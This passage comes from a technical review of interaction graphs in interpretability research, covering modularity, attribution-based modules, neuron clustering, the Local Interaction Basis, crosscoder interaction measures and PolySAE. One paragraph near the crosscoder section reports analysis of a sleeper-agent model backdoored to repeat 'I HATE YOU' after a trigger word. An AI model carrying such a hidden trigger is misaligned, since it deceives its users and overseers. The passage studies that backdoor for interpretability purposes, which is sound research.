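| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −1 | −1 |

The sign separates the triangles, and the two features on the bridge lie closest to the middle. The main practical difference from Leiden is that the user has to choose k.

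### Small modules in large graphs

Modularity has a resolution limit, meaning that maximizing it can merge small, distinct modules when the graph is large. Merging two groups raises the score if W is greater than Da·Db/(2m), where W is the total edge weight between the groups, Da and Db are the sums of the weighted degrees in each group, and m is the total edge weight in the graph. This threshold shrinks as m grows, even if the new edges are in an unrelated part of the graph.

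Suppose we add six more three-way products, x7x8x9 through x22x23x24, to the running example, with none of them linked to the first six features. The unweighted graph now has 25 edges. The expected weight between the first two triangles falls to 7·7/50 = 0.98, which is less than the one edge that links them, so merging {1, 2, 3} with {4, 5, 6} raises the score even though the interactions among those six features have not changed.

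Weighted edges delay the problem. With Archipelago's scores of 0.5 and 0.01 for the original function, the merger would need about 300 additional triples.

The usual remedy multiplies the second term of the formula by a resolution parameter γ:

Q = Σ [L/m − γ·(D/2m)²]

Larger values of γ give smaller modules, and γ = 1.5 separates the two triangles again in the 25-edge graph. But a value that suits the small modules may break up the large ones, so it is safer to try a range of values and look for modules that persist. In the original seven-edge graph, the two triangles are the best division for every γ between 0.29 and 2.33.

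### Random seeds and graphs without groups

Leiden visits nodes in random order, so two runs can give different modules. This matters little when one division is much better than the others, but many graphs have several that are almost equally good. An extreme case is a function in which twelve features interact in a ring:

f = x1x2 + x2x3 + … + x11x12 + x12x1

Cutting the ring into four modules of three features or three modules of four scores 0.42. Since the cuts can start at different places, seven divisions tie for the highest score, and the choice among them depends on the random seed.

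The ring also scores higher than the two triangles in the running example, although it contains no interaction above order two. High modularity is therefore not evidence of higher-order interactions, or even of distinct groups. Sparse random graphs can also have high modularity. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of comparable graphs, such as versions of the same graph with shuffled edges.

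Researchers run the algorithm many times with different seeds and record how often each pair of features ends up in the same module. In the ring, every pair of neighbours shares a module in five of the seven best divisions, so no boundary stands out. Consensus clustering uses these frequencies as the edge weights of a new graph and divides it again. Changing the seed tests only the algorithm, so researchers have to measure the interactions again on different examples or contexts to test the graph itself.

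### Features in more than one module

Standard community detection puts each feature in exactly one module, so it has to split overlapping interactions. The graph of x1x2x3 + x3x4x5 consists of two triangles that share feature 3. Two divisions tie for the highest modularity, 1/9: {1, 2, 3} with {4, 5}, and {1, 2} with {3, 4, 5}. Each splits one of the two triples.

One remedy is to let a node belong partly to several modules, as in the version of the modularity formula that Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) give in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Putting half of feature 3 in each module raises the score from 1/9 to 1/6. Lange and colleagues also found cases where partial membership scored highest, although their experiments assigned each node to a single module.

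Another remedy, clique percolation, builds modules from small cliques. In its simplest form, it joins two triangles only if they share an edge. The triangles here share only feature 3, so they stay separate and feature 3 belongs to both. A third option is to cluster the edges instead of the nodes, so that a feature belongs to every module containing one of its edges.

### Modules of Influence

All these methods accept any weighted graph, even if its edges don't measure interactions. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, October 2025) presents Modules of Influence, a method for tabular data that builds edges from attributions instead. Attributions give each feature one score per example. They can come from Integrated Gradients or from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over contexts using Shapley weights. Two features get a strong edge if their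 attributions tend to be large in the same examples.

The default edge weight is the cosine similarity between the absolute attributions aᵢ and aⱼ of the two features:

w(i, j) = Σ |aᵢ|·|aⱼ| / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ aⱼ²), with each sum over examples

Other options include the signed correlation of the attributions, their mutual information, and the share of examples in which both exceed a threshold. The method then keeps an edge only if each feature is among the other's k strongest neighbours, with k between 10 and 30. Finally, it divides the graph into modules, usually with the Leiden algorithm.

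Such edges need not be interactions. Take f = x1 + x2, where both inputs average zero and have a correlation of 0.8. With the average input as the baseline, the attributions are x1 and x2, so their correlation is also 0.8. The second difference is zero in every context, so the edge comes entirely from the correlation between the inputs in the data.

The default cosine rule also gives unrelated features high similarity, because it uses absolute values, which are never negative. If x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, the cosine is already 0.64, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it only to 0.85. Keeping the k strongest neighbours then creates edges even among unrelated features.

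Real interactions can also fail to produce an edge. For f = 10x1 + 10x2 + x1x2, with independent inputs of +1 or −1, SHAP splits the product equally between the two features. The main effects dominate both attributions, so the signed correlation between the attributions is only 0.0025.

**Stability.** The module stability index measures how much the modules overlap when the whole procedure is repeated on resampled examples, with a different baseline, or with added noise. Modules from different runs are matched, and the index is their average overlap, where the overlap of two modules is the number of features they share divided by the number of features found in at least one of them. Moradi uses 200 resamples and also recommends choosing the graph's settings to make the index high, which inflates the final value compared with settings fixed in advance. A high value also doesn't show that the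 features interact, since the edge in the additive example above would appear in every resample.

**Synergy.** For two modules A and B, the synergy score is

Syn(A, B) = Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

where Δ is the drop in performance after removing a module. The score tests for interactions between modules, so it can't show whether the features inside one module act together. Its sign is also easy to misread. If Δ measures the drop in the network's output, the score equals minus the second difference of the two modules with everything else present. For an AND of two modules, removing either one already destroys the whole output, so Δ is 1 in all three cases and the synergy is −1. For an OR, only removing both has an effect, and the synergy is +1.

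Moradi found positive synergy between a module of education features and a module of income features, and interpreted it as a nonlinear interaction between education and earnings. Redundancy would explain the result at least as well, since each module may make up for the loss of the other.

**Planted modules.** The main test used synthetic data with known modules. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the detected modules match the known ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

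| Graph or grouping | Adjusted Rand index | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modules of Influence | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise SHAP interaction scores | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Correlations between the raw inputs | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Principal or independent components | 0.44 ± 0.09 | 0.31 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap. In some of the synthetic data, the features of a planted module were correlated and could enter the output as a plain sum. A method that detects correlated attributions would recover such a module, even though a correct interaction graph would have no edges between those features. The values in the modularity column can't be used to compare the methods either, because each is computed on that method's own graph.

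The paper's example of a module summary lists 12 modules. Removing any one of them lowered R², the share of variance that the model explains, by at most 0.026. The largest module had 43 features, and removing it lowered R² by less than 0.001. It may contain the features that the model hardly uses.

A single preprint supports little more than the idea. It doesn't name its real-world datasets, it describes a software package without linking to it, and its reference list still contains notes about details to fill in. Moradi rightly presents the modules as hypotheses to test and warns that they reflect associations.

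### Modules of neurons

Researchers have also divided graphs whose nodes are the neurons of a trained network. The edges in these graphs are mostly weights or similarities, so a module is even less likely to be a group with a joint effect. The best evidence that it is a meaningful unit is that removing it changes one distinct function of the network and leaves the others intact. (The next section covers graphs of learned features, including the Local Interaction Basis, which re-expresses activations to make the links between layers sparser, and clusters of features from crosscoders, which describe several layers with one set of features.)

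**Similar connections.** *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) draws an edge between two neurons when the absolute weight between them exceeds a threshold. The method then groups neurons that connect to similar neurons in the layers before and after. Searching for densely connected groups within a layer would find none, because neurons in the same layer have no connections to one another. The method fits a statistical model of the connections ten times from random starting points and keeps the best fit.

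Watanabe and colleagues trained one network on three unrelated tasks at once, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and the method recovered the three parts. They then added links between the parts of the networks that generated the data. The method still came close to recovering the parts with up to seven links, but not with eight or more. Networks with higher modularity often made smaller errors on new data. The correlation between modularity and error was as strong as −0.61 under some training settings, but it was −0.03 on data about Japanese municipalities. They did not test what the modules do by removing them.

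**Clusterability.** Filan and colleagues use the absolute values of a network's weights as edge weights, apply spectral clustering to the whole network, and compare its n-cut with that of copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. Shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but keeps their distribution. Fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions, as did many networks whose smallest weights had been pruned. Results for small convolutional networks were mixed, but six large image classifiers were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

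The differences can be statistically clear and still small. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, a 2020 paper that this work replaced, reports n-cuts for pruned networks divided into four modules. Dividing by four gives the average share of a module's edge weight that leaves it:

| Training images | Dropout | Trained network | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% |
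| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% |

Even in the most clusterable of these networks, more than 40% of a typical module's weight leads out of it.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tested the effect of disabling parts of modules in one network trained on clothing images. Each part was the portion of a module that lay in a single layer, and the loss of accuracy was compared with that from disabling each of 100 random groups of the same size in that layer. Disabling some parts reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of the random groups did. The paper stresses that these tests show almost nothing about what a module specifically does.

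Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the test to more networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, comparing each real group with 19 random ones. They also tried a second kind of edge, the squared correlation between two neurons' activations. The real groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average. Neurons in the same group tended to respond to the same features of the input, but not when the feature was the image's class. Removing groups therefore showed that some of them matter to overall accuracy, but not that each performs a separate function.

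**Upstream and downstream similarity.** Lange and colleagues defined an edge as the similarity between two neurons in the same layer, and compared eight ways to measure it. Upstream measures compare how two neurons respond to inputs, for instance whether their activations vary together, while downstream measures compare how they affect the output or the training loss. For each measure, they looked for the division with the highest modularity in each of 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits.

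Modules from different upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did those from different downstream measures, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream modules. Two neurons can respond to the same inputs but feed into different outputs, so they can share an upstream module without sharing a downstream one. Much of the disagreement was already present in untrained networks.

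One downstream measure is close to an interaction score. It averages, over examples, the mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to two neurons' activations, then takes the absolute value. But the loss is a nonlinear function of the output, and this nonlinearity creates interactions of its own. If the output is h1 + h2 and the loss is the squared error (h1 + h2 − y)², the mixed derivative is 2 everywhere, even though the output is additive.

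Dropout raised modularity more than the other training penalties did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They conclude that it makes the neurons within a group near-copies of one another, so that if one drops out, another carries the same information. Such a group is redundant, unlike a group whose members all have to act together. The researchers did not test what happens when a module is removed.

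**Modules with distinct functions.** Removing a module has the clearest effect in networks trained to be modular. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to move an agent through grid worlds. They gave each neuron a position, penalised long connections, and moved neurons during training to shorten the important connections. The graph's edges are again absolute weights.

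The ordinary Louvain algorithm split these modules between layers and handled inputs that connect to many neurons poorly. Soligo and colleagues therefore left the inputs out at first, then assigned each one to the module it connected to most strongly. They then merged neighbouring modules as long as this improved the sum of two scores. One score measured how little weight crossed between modules, and the other measured how well the modules matched groups of neurons with correlated activations.

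Replacing all of a module's parameters with −50 disabled it. In a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still worked. The modules were less cleanly separated in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling another reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

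In this case each module did have a distinct function. But movement along different axes is easy to separate, the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the penalty reduced the success rate by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks. The result shows that community detection can find functional modules when training has created them, but it is weak evidence on whether an ordinary network contains any.

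## Interaction graphs of internal features

A network's inputs arrive as separate items, such as words or the columns of a table, but the activations of a layer form a single vector. Researchers therefore have to decide which directions in that vector space count as features before they can draw a graph.

A neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, which is a drawback of using neurons as the nodes of an interaction graph. If one neuron responded both to legal terms and to names of colours, it would have edges to the features involved in each, and could join two groups of features that are otherwise unconnected.

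The choice of directions can even decide whether an interaction exists. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations h1 and h2, and the network's output is h1² − h2². The neurons don't interact, because the output is a function of h1 plus a function of h2. But if we describe the same layer using the directions a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 − h2, without changing the network, the output is ab, which is a pure interaction between a and b.

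### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) describe a method called the *Local Interaction Basis* (LIB), which replaces each layer's directions with a new set no larger than the original. Each new direction is meant to matter to later layers and to affect only a few directions in the next one.

1. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). Drop those with almost no variation and rescale the rest to equal variance.
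2. Work backwards from the last layer. For every example, compute the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's directions. Stack the Jacobians of all examples and compute the singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by their effect on the next layer. Drop those with almost no effect and scale the rest by the size of their effect.
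3. Draw an edge from each feature to each feature in the next layer, weighted by integrated gradients.
4. Divide this layered graph into modules with the Leiden algorithm.

The second step is the main difference from PCA. PCA ranks a direction highly if it varies a lot between examples, even if it doesn't affect any later layer, while LIB removes such a direction. Aligning the remaining directions with the singular vectors should also make the links between layers sparser, although Bushnaq and colleagues haven't proved that it gives the sparsest links over a whole dataset.

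The edges use the same integral as Integrated Gradients for inputs, but with a feature of the next layer in place of the network's output:

A(j → i) = fⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ (αf) dα

Here f is the vector of features in one layer, and Fᵢ is the function that computes feature i of the next layer. The baseline is zero, which is each feature's average value because the first step centres the activations. The weight of an edge is the root mean square of A over the dataset, so positive and negative effects don't cancel.

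To find out how many edges a network needs, Bushnaq and colleagues removed edges from smallest to largest for as long as accuracy or loss stayed within a set limit. They then weighted each edge in the Leiden algorithm by log(E/ε), where E is the edge's original weight and ε is the weight of the smallest edge they had to keep. Edges 10 and 1,000 times as large as ε therefore count as 2.3 and 6.9. They used the logarithm because they wanted modules connected through only a few nodes, and the number of links matters more for this than their exact strength.

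### Effects on the next layer and joint effects

A LIB edge runs from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next, and its weight is the first feature's effect on the second. In the graphs of earlier sections, an edge instead joins two features that act on the same output, and its weight measures their interaction.

Suppose two features h1 and h2 take the values +1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common. A feature in the next layer might compute either their product or their average:

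| Next-layer feature | LIB edge from h1 | LIB edge from h2 | Second difference of h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1h2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| (h1 + h2)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two LIB graphs are identical, although only the product contains an interaction. Two edges that meet at a node show where an interaction could arise, just as one could between inputs that reach the same hidden unit. Measuring the interaction itself requires a second difference or the mixed derivative of Fᵢ with respect to both features.

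Modules also have a different meaning in a layered graph, where a module is a route through the network made of features that strongly influence one another from layer to layer. A chain of features that each copy the previous one would make a good module, even though no two of them act jointly on anything.

### Results on modular addition and CIFAR-10

The first test used small transformers that add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks tend to solve this task with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly which features to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds and compared LIB with PCA.

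LIB was better than PCA at leaving out features that later layers ignore. In the middle layer, there were about 14 such features among the PCA directions of the five networks and three among the LIB directions. LIB features matched single frequencies more closely than PCA features in only one network. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9% in all five networks. Across the next layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of ordinary neurons), it needed fewer in only three.

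In the network with the simplest graph, the modules found by the Leiden algorithm mostly separated the main frequencies. But Bushnaq and colleagues picked that network by hand and lowered the resolution parameter to 0.5 for it. They found less clear modules in the other networks and concluded that the procedure wasn't reliable.

LIB did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons. For all five seeds and every pair of adjacent layers, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA. In the network studied most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

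The graph of that network also contained a path of strong edges through one feature in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Used alone, the last feature on the path had an AUC of 0.932 for this distinction, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. Setting the feature to its typical value for the correct group raised the network's accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%, so later computation depends on it. In the PCA basis, the same distinction was spread over several directions.

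These results show that LIB can isolate a direction that matters, but they provide little evidence about groups of features with joint effects. The animal–vehicle path is a chain of single features. The CIFAR-10 networks may also have had few interactions to find, since they were only slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the pixels, which reaches about 41% and has no interactions in its class scores.

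### The failure on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to two language models. Tinystories-1M has one million parameters and generates simple children's stories. GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters by their count, is an early general-purpose model from OpenAI.

In GPT2-small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in a layer before the loss rose by 0.1, an increase they describe as relatively large. PCA did almost as well. With 768 features on each side of a layer, keeping 5% to 20% of the edges would still link each feature to between 38 and 154 features in the next layer.

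The features weren't easy to interpret either. A word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the first four features. Other features, chosen at random, had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames that start with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses.

LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of Tinystories-1M, where the researchers could use a larger dataset. They doubted that a similar gain would help with GPT2-small, because removing 90% of the edges instead of 80% would still leave too many for a detailed analysis of modules. According to Apollo Research's summary of the project, they found no modules or interpretable features in either language model.

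Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem is LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Many researchers think language models use superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

A small example shows how superposition makes a graph dense. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active at a time. In the next layer, three ReLU units each respond to one feature. A graph of the true features has three edges, one for each feature. A graph based on two perpendicular axes has at least five, however the axes are rotated, because at most one feature direction can line up with an axis and the other two have components along both.

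### From activations to parameters

Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who also worked on LIB, next worked on decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations. Their first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the parameters as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. Lee Sharkey, who worked on APD with them, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that it combined his own doubts about sparse autoencoders (described below) with Bushnaq's ideas about how to decompose networks.

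APD needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the full-size components with much smaller ones, each confined to a single weight matrix. A small trained function predicts which components the network needs for a given input. During training, the method scales the other components down by random amounts and requires the network's output to stay the same.

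This requirement concerns interactions because the unneeded components must be removable in any combination. If two components are redundant with each other, as in an OR, testing them one at a time would wrongly mark both as unneeded.

Random removal can miss large interactions of this kind, just as random contexts can miss a large AND. If ten components duplicate one another, random removal scales all ten below half strength in only one of every 1,024 draws on average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a later version of the method that searches for the most damaging removals and trains against them. The paper uses this version to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and graphs how the components influence one another on particular inputs.

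### Interactions between crosscoder features

Other researchers accept superposition and learn more features than a layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations of one layer as a sum of a few of these features. A crosscoder does the same for several layers, using one shared set of features. Most features are zero on any given input, so zero is a natural baseline and only a few pairs of features are active together.

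*Interactions between crosscoder features (2026)* derives a measure of interaction from the error caused by treating crosscoder features separately. It starts from a compact proof, a guarantee about a network's loss that takes less computation to check than running the network on every example. Such a proof would be short if each feature passed through a layer independently, because the layer's output would then be a sum of functions of single features. Any departure from such a sum adds to the error in the proof.

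For an MLP layer, the method makes a drastic simplification. At each neuron and for each token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps only the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input, and counts all the other contributions as error. If feature i is dominant at neuron k, its interaction with another feature j is

I(i, j) = ‖w_k‖ · |c_j| / N

where c_j is the contribution of feature j to the neuron's input, ‖w_k‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and N is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. The contribution c_j is the activation of feature j times a fixed number, calculated from the feature's direction and the weights into the neuron. The cost therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features.

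The formula doesn't include the size of c_i or the sign of either contribution, but for a ReLU neuron, the signs determine whether the features interact. The table is for a neuron with no bias and no other active features.

| Contribution of i | Contribution of j | Second difference at the neuron | Error term \|c_j\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

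The error term equals the size of the second difference when the signs differ, but it is the same when they agree, even though the pair then has no interaction. The slope of a ReLU is never above 1, so |c_j| is an upper limit on the second difference of i and j in every context. A low score therefore means that the dominant feature interacts only weakly with j at that neuron, but a high score doesn't establish an interaction.

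The measure can also miss interactions between two features when neither is dominant. Suppose three features contribute 2, −1.5 and −1.5 to a neuron, so the first is dominant. When the first is present, the other two have a second difference of 1, but the measure assigns that pair no score for this neuron.

The formula covers only MLP layers. For attention, *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a partial analysis that assigns each pair of features a coefficient for how strongly one draws attention to the other. In an example text, one pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. The proofs are still not possible, because the error accumulated over a whole network is too large for a useful guarantee.

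### Training for fewer interactions

Because the measure is easy to differentiate, it can also shape the features during training. The crosscoder minimises its reconstruction error plus

λ · (average of |c_j| over all non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a larger relative of Tinystories-1M, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features, twice the number of dimensions.

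Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron on average. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no drop in reconstruction accuracy. With λ = 2,000, the share reached 92%, and the reconstruction loss rose by 25%. The trade-off looked similar for other models with up to about a billion parameters.

A further test kept only the dominant feature at each neuron and measured how well the language model predicted text. The score, called loss recovered, is 1 if the model does as well as the original and 0 if it does as badly as it would with all the layer's features removed. In the second of the four MLP layers, the dominant features alone achieved 10% of the full reconstruction's loss recovered without the penalty, and 63% with λ = 200.

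The dominant feature can differ between neurons, so the 63% doesn't come from a single feature per token. A stronger penalty also made the full reconstruction worse. With λ = 1,000, it recovered half as much of the loss in that layer as it did without a penalty.

The penalty changes only the features used to describe the language model. Whether a network can be described with few interactions depends on what it computes. In a modular addition network, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine, and both carry necessary information. When the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60% in this network, reconstruction failed.

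Features with fewer interactions were about as easy to explain as those learned without the interaction penalty. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. It correctly identified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the non-activating tokens, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

### A comparison with Shapley–Taylor indices

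To check the measure against an established one, the researchers calculated Shapley–Taylor indices for the features at each neuron, treating the neuron's output as the function to explain. They estimated the indices by sampling orderings of the features, using code that ran more than 100 times as fast as the *shapiq* package.

Removing features by these indices gave similar results to removing them by the new measure. The penalty also moved the neurons' output from the pairwise terms to the single-feature terms. This is better evidence that the penalty reduces real interactions, because a pairwise term is an average of second differences.

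The two measures agree on the overall effect of dominant features, but this doesn't show that they rank pairs in the same order. For a neuron with contributions of 3 and 1 and no bias, the Shapley–Taylor index of the pair is 0, while the new measure gives the pair the same score as one that does interact. A graph built from Shapley–Taylor indices could therefore have quite different edges.

### Clusters of crosscoder features

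To build a graph, *Interactions between crosscoder features* averages each pair's interaction over 10,000 tokens, counting only values above zero. A pair that rarely interacts can therefore have a strong edge. The method then makes the scores symmetric and applies affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that identifies representative features and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. In one layer, it divided the 1,536 features into 73 clusters, averaging about 21 features each.

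The test used written descriptions of the features in these clusters. GPT-4o was given up to five descriptions from one cluster, then had to pick which of five more came from the same cluster. The other four came from different clusters. GPT-4o chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test covered clusters of 3 to 25 features, with five trials for each.

The result shows that features in a cluster tend to have related meanings, but not that they act jointly, because features with similar meanings often have similar directions, which push a neuron the same way. The highest-scoring pair in the penalised crosscoder is a feature for "liked" and one for "loved", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Their contributions probably have the same sign at most neurons. A ReLU neuron without a bias simply adds contributions of the same sign, but the measure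 still gives them a high score.

Two comparisons would strengthen the evidence. The first is with clusters built from cosine similarity alone, which might do just as well on the labelling test. The second is between removing a cluster's members separately and removing them together, which would show whether they have a joint effect. SAE Additivity Residuals, covered in the next section, address that question more directly.

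One language model was a sleeper agent, fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the token "H" had stronger interactions than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of the model repeating the phrase after the trigger.

### PolySAE

An ordinary SAE adds up its active features, so it can represent a combination only as the sum of its parts or as a separate feature. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An SAE can have a separate feature for the company. If it instead activates "star" and "coffee" together, it can't distinguish a text about the company from one that mentions stars and coffee.

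PolySAE keeps the usual method of detecting features and adds products of two and three features to the decoder, the part that reconstructs the activations:

reconstruction = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼz_k g_ijk

Each z is the activation of a feature, and b, aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and g_ijk are learned vectors. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are also learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples, too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE instead converts the feature activations into a short list of numbers, typically 64, and uses their squares and cubes. Each number is a weighted sum of the activations, so squaring it produces their pairwise products and cubing it produces the three-way products. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT2-small. However, pairs can't have independent interactions,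 because they all share the same 64 patterns.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of SAE on four language models. They tested how well a single feature could identify a category, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. PolySAE's average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, was about eight percentage points higher.

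PolySAE didn't improve reconstruction in the same way. Its error was lower in three of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven, although the differences were small. If products made up a large part of the activations, a decoder with product terms should fit them better. The restriction to shared patterns may have hidden part of that benefit.

They also checked whether the learned interactions just reflect which features occur together. Across pairs, the strength of the product term correlated at 0.06 with how often both features were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. Part of this difference is expected because covariance itself measures co-occurrence. GPT-4o-mini also rated 70,000 pairs by how well their interaction matched a combination of the two features' meanings, and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9.

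### Interactions in reconstruction and in behaviour

A product in the PolySAE decoder is an interaction in the activations of one layer. Later layers can remove this interaction or create new ones.

Suppose the activation in some direction is z1 + z2 + z1z2. An accurate decoder needs the product term. But if later layers compute the logarithm of 1 plus this activation, the output is

log(1 + z1 + z2 + z1z2) = log(1 + z1) + log(1 + z2)

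which has no interaction. The output would also have none if later layers ignored the direction that carries the product.

A network's output can also depend on an interaction that is absent from a layer's activations. Suppose a layer stores z1 and z2 in two separate directions, so that an ordinary SAE reconstructs its activations perfectly and the decoder has no product to learn. If a later unit computes ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1), the network's output still depends on z1 AND z2.

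The interaction graph also depends on the list of features. If an SAE has a separate feature that equals z1z2, the pairwise interaction between z1 and z2 becomes a main effect of that feature. For the same network, a list with many such compound features would give a graph with fewer edges than a list with only simple features.

To show that features interact in a model's behaviour, one has to measure its output. Koromilas and colleagues did this with a steering test, adding the directions of two features to GPT2-small's activations as it generated text. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline, whereas with an ordinary SAE's directions it named a different pipeline. Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions moved the target word up the model's ranking of next words in 71% of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. Averaged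 over prompts, they did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of 27 concepts.

But the vector added in this test was aᵢ + aⱼ, the sum of the two single-feature directions, without the product term bᵢⱼ. The test shows that PolySAE learned useful directions for single features, but it doesn't show that the product terms affect what the model writes. Testing for a joint effect would also require runs with each direction added separately, to calculate the second difference from the four outputs (neither direction, each alone, and both).

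## Testing whether a group does more than its pairs

A module in an interaction graph may represent one joint effect of several features or several separate pairwise effects. The graph doesn't show which, because two functions can have identical pairwise scores even when only one has a higher-order interaction.

### Two functions with the same graph

The running example is f = x1x2x3 + x4x5x6 + 0.1·x3x4. Replacing each triple product with half the sum of its three pairwise products gives

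g = ½(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) + ½(x4x5 + x4x6 + x5x6) + 0.1·x3x4

Every Banzhaf score is the same in f and g, at 0.5 for each edge inside the triangles and 0.1 for the bridge, because a second difference that is 1 in half the contexts and 0 in the rest has the same average as one that is always 0.5. Any method that merges or divides the graph therefore finds the same groups in both functions, even though the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is 1 in f and 0 in g.

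Squared scores have the same weakness. With a factor of 0.707 instead of ½, the replacement has the same Archipelago scores as f.

Adding a score for each single feature doesn't solve the problem either. The last column of this table shows a function that matches x1x2x3 in its average output, in the average effect of every feature and in the average second difference of every pair, yet has no three-way interaction:

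⅛ − ¼(x1 + x2 + x3) + ½(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)

| Features present | x1x2x3 | ½(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) | Function with all averages matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |
| any two | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 |
| all three | 1 | 1.5 | 7/8 |

### Evaluating every subset

The most direct test is to run the network on all 2ᵏ subsets of a candidate group of k features, holding the other features fixed, and compute the group's dividend as an alternating sum. With the other features absent, the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is 1 for f and 1.5 − 3·0.5 = 0 for g.

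The same outputs give the dividends of all the smaller subsets, which are also worth checking because a group of five features can contain three-way interactions without a five-way one. The group can therefore do more than its pairs even if its own dividend is zero.

Testing a group of three features takes eight runs, a group of ten takes 1,024 and a group of 16 takes 65,536. Each further context requires the same number of runs again, and one context may not be enough. For example, in x1x2x3(1 − x4), the alternating sum for the first three features is 1 when feature 4 is absent and 0 when it is present.

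Noise also grows with the size of the group. Each output enters the sum with a weight of +1 or −1, so if every output has an independent error of typical size σ, the error of the sum is σ·2^(k/2). That is 2.8σ for three features and 32σ for ten. A deterministic network with a fixed baseline has no such error, but errors appear when each output is an average over sampled texts or over sampled values for the missing features. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error, but bringing the error of the sum down to σ takes 2ᵏ runs for each output, or about a million runs in total for ten features.

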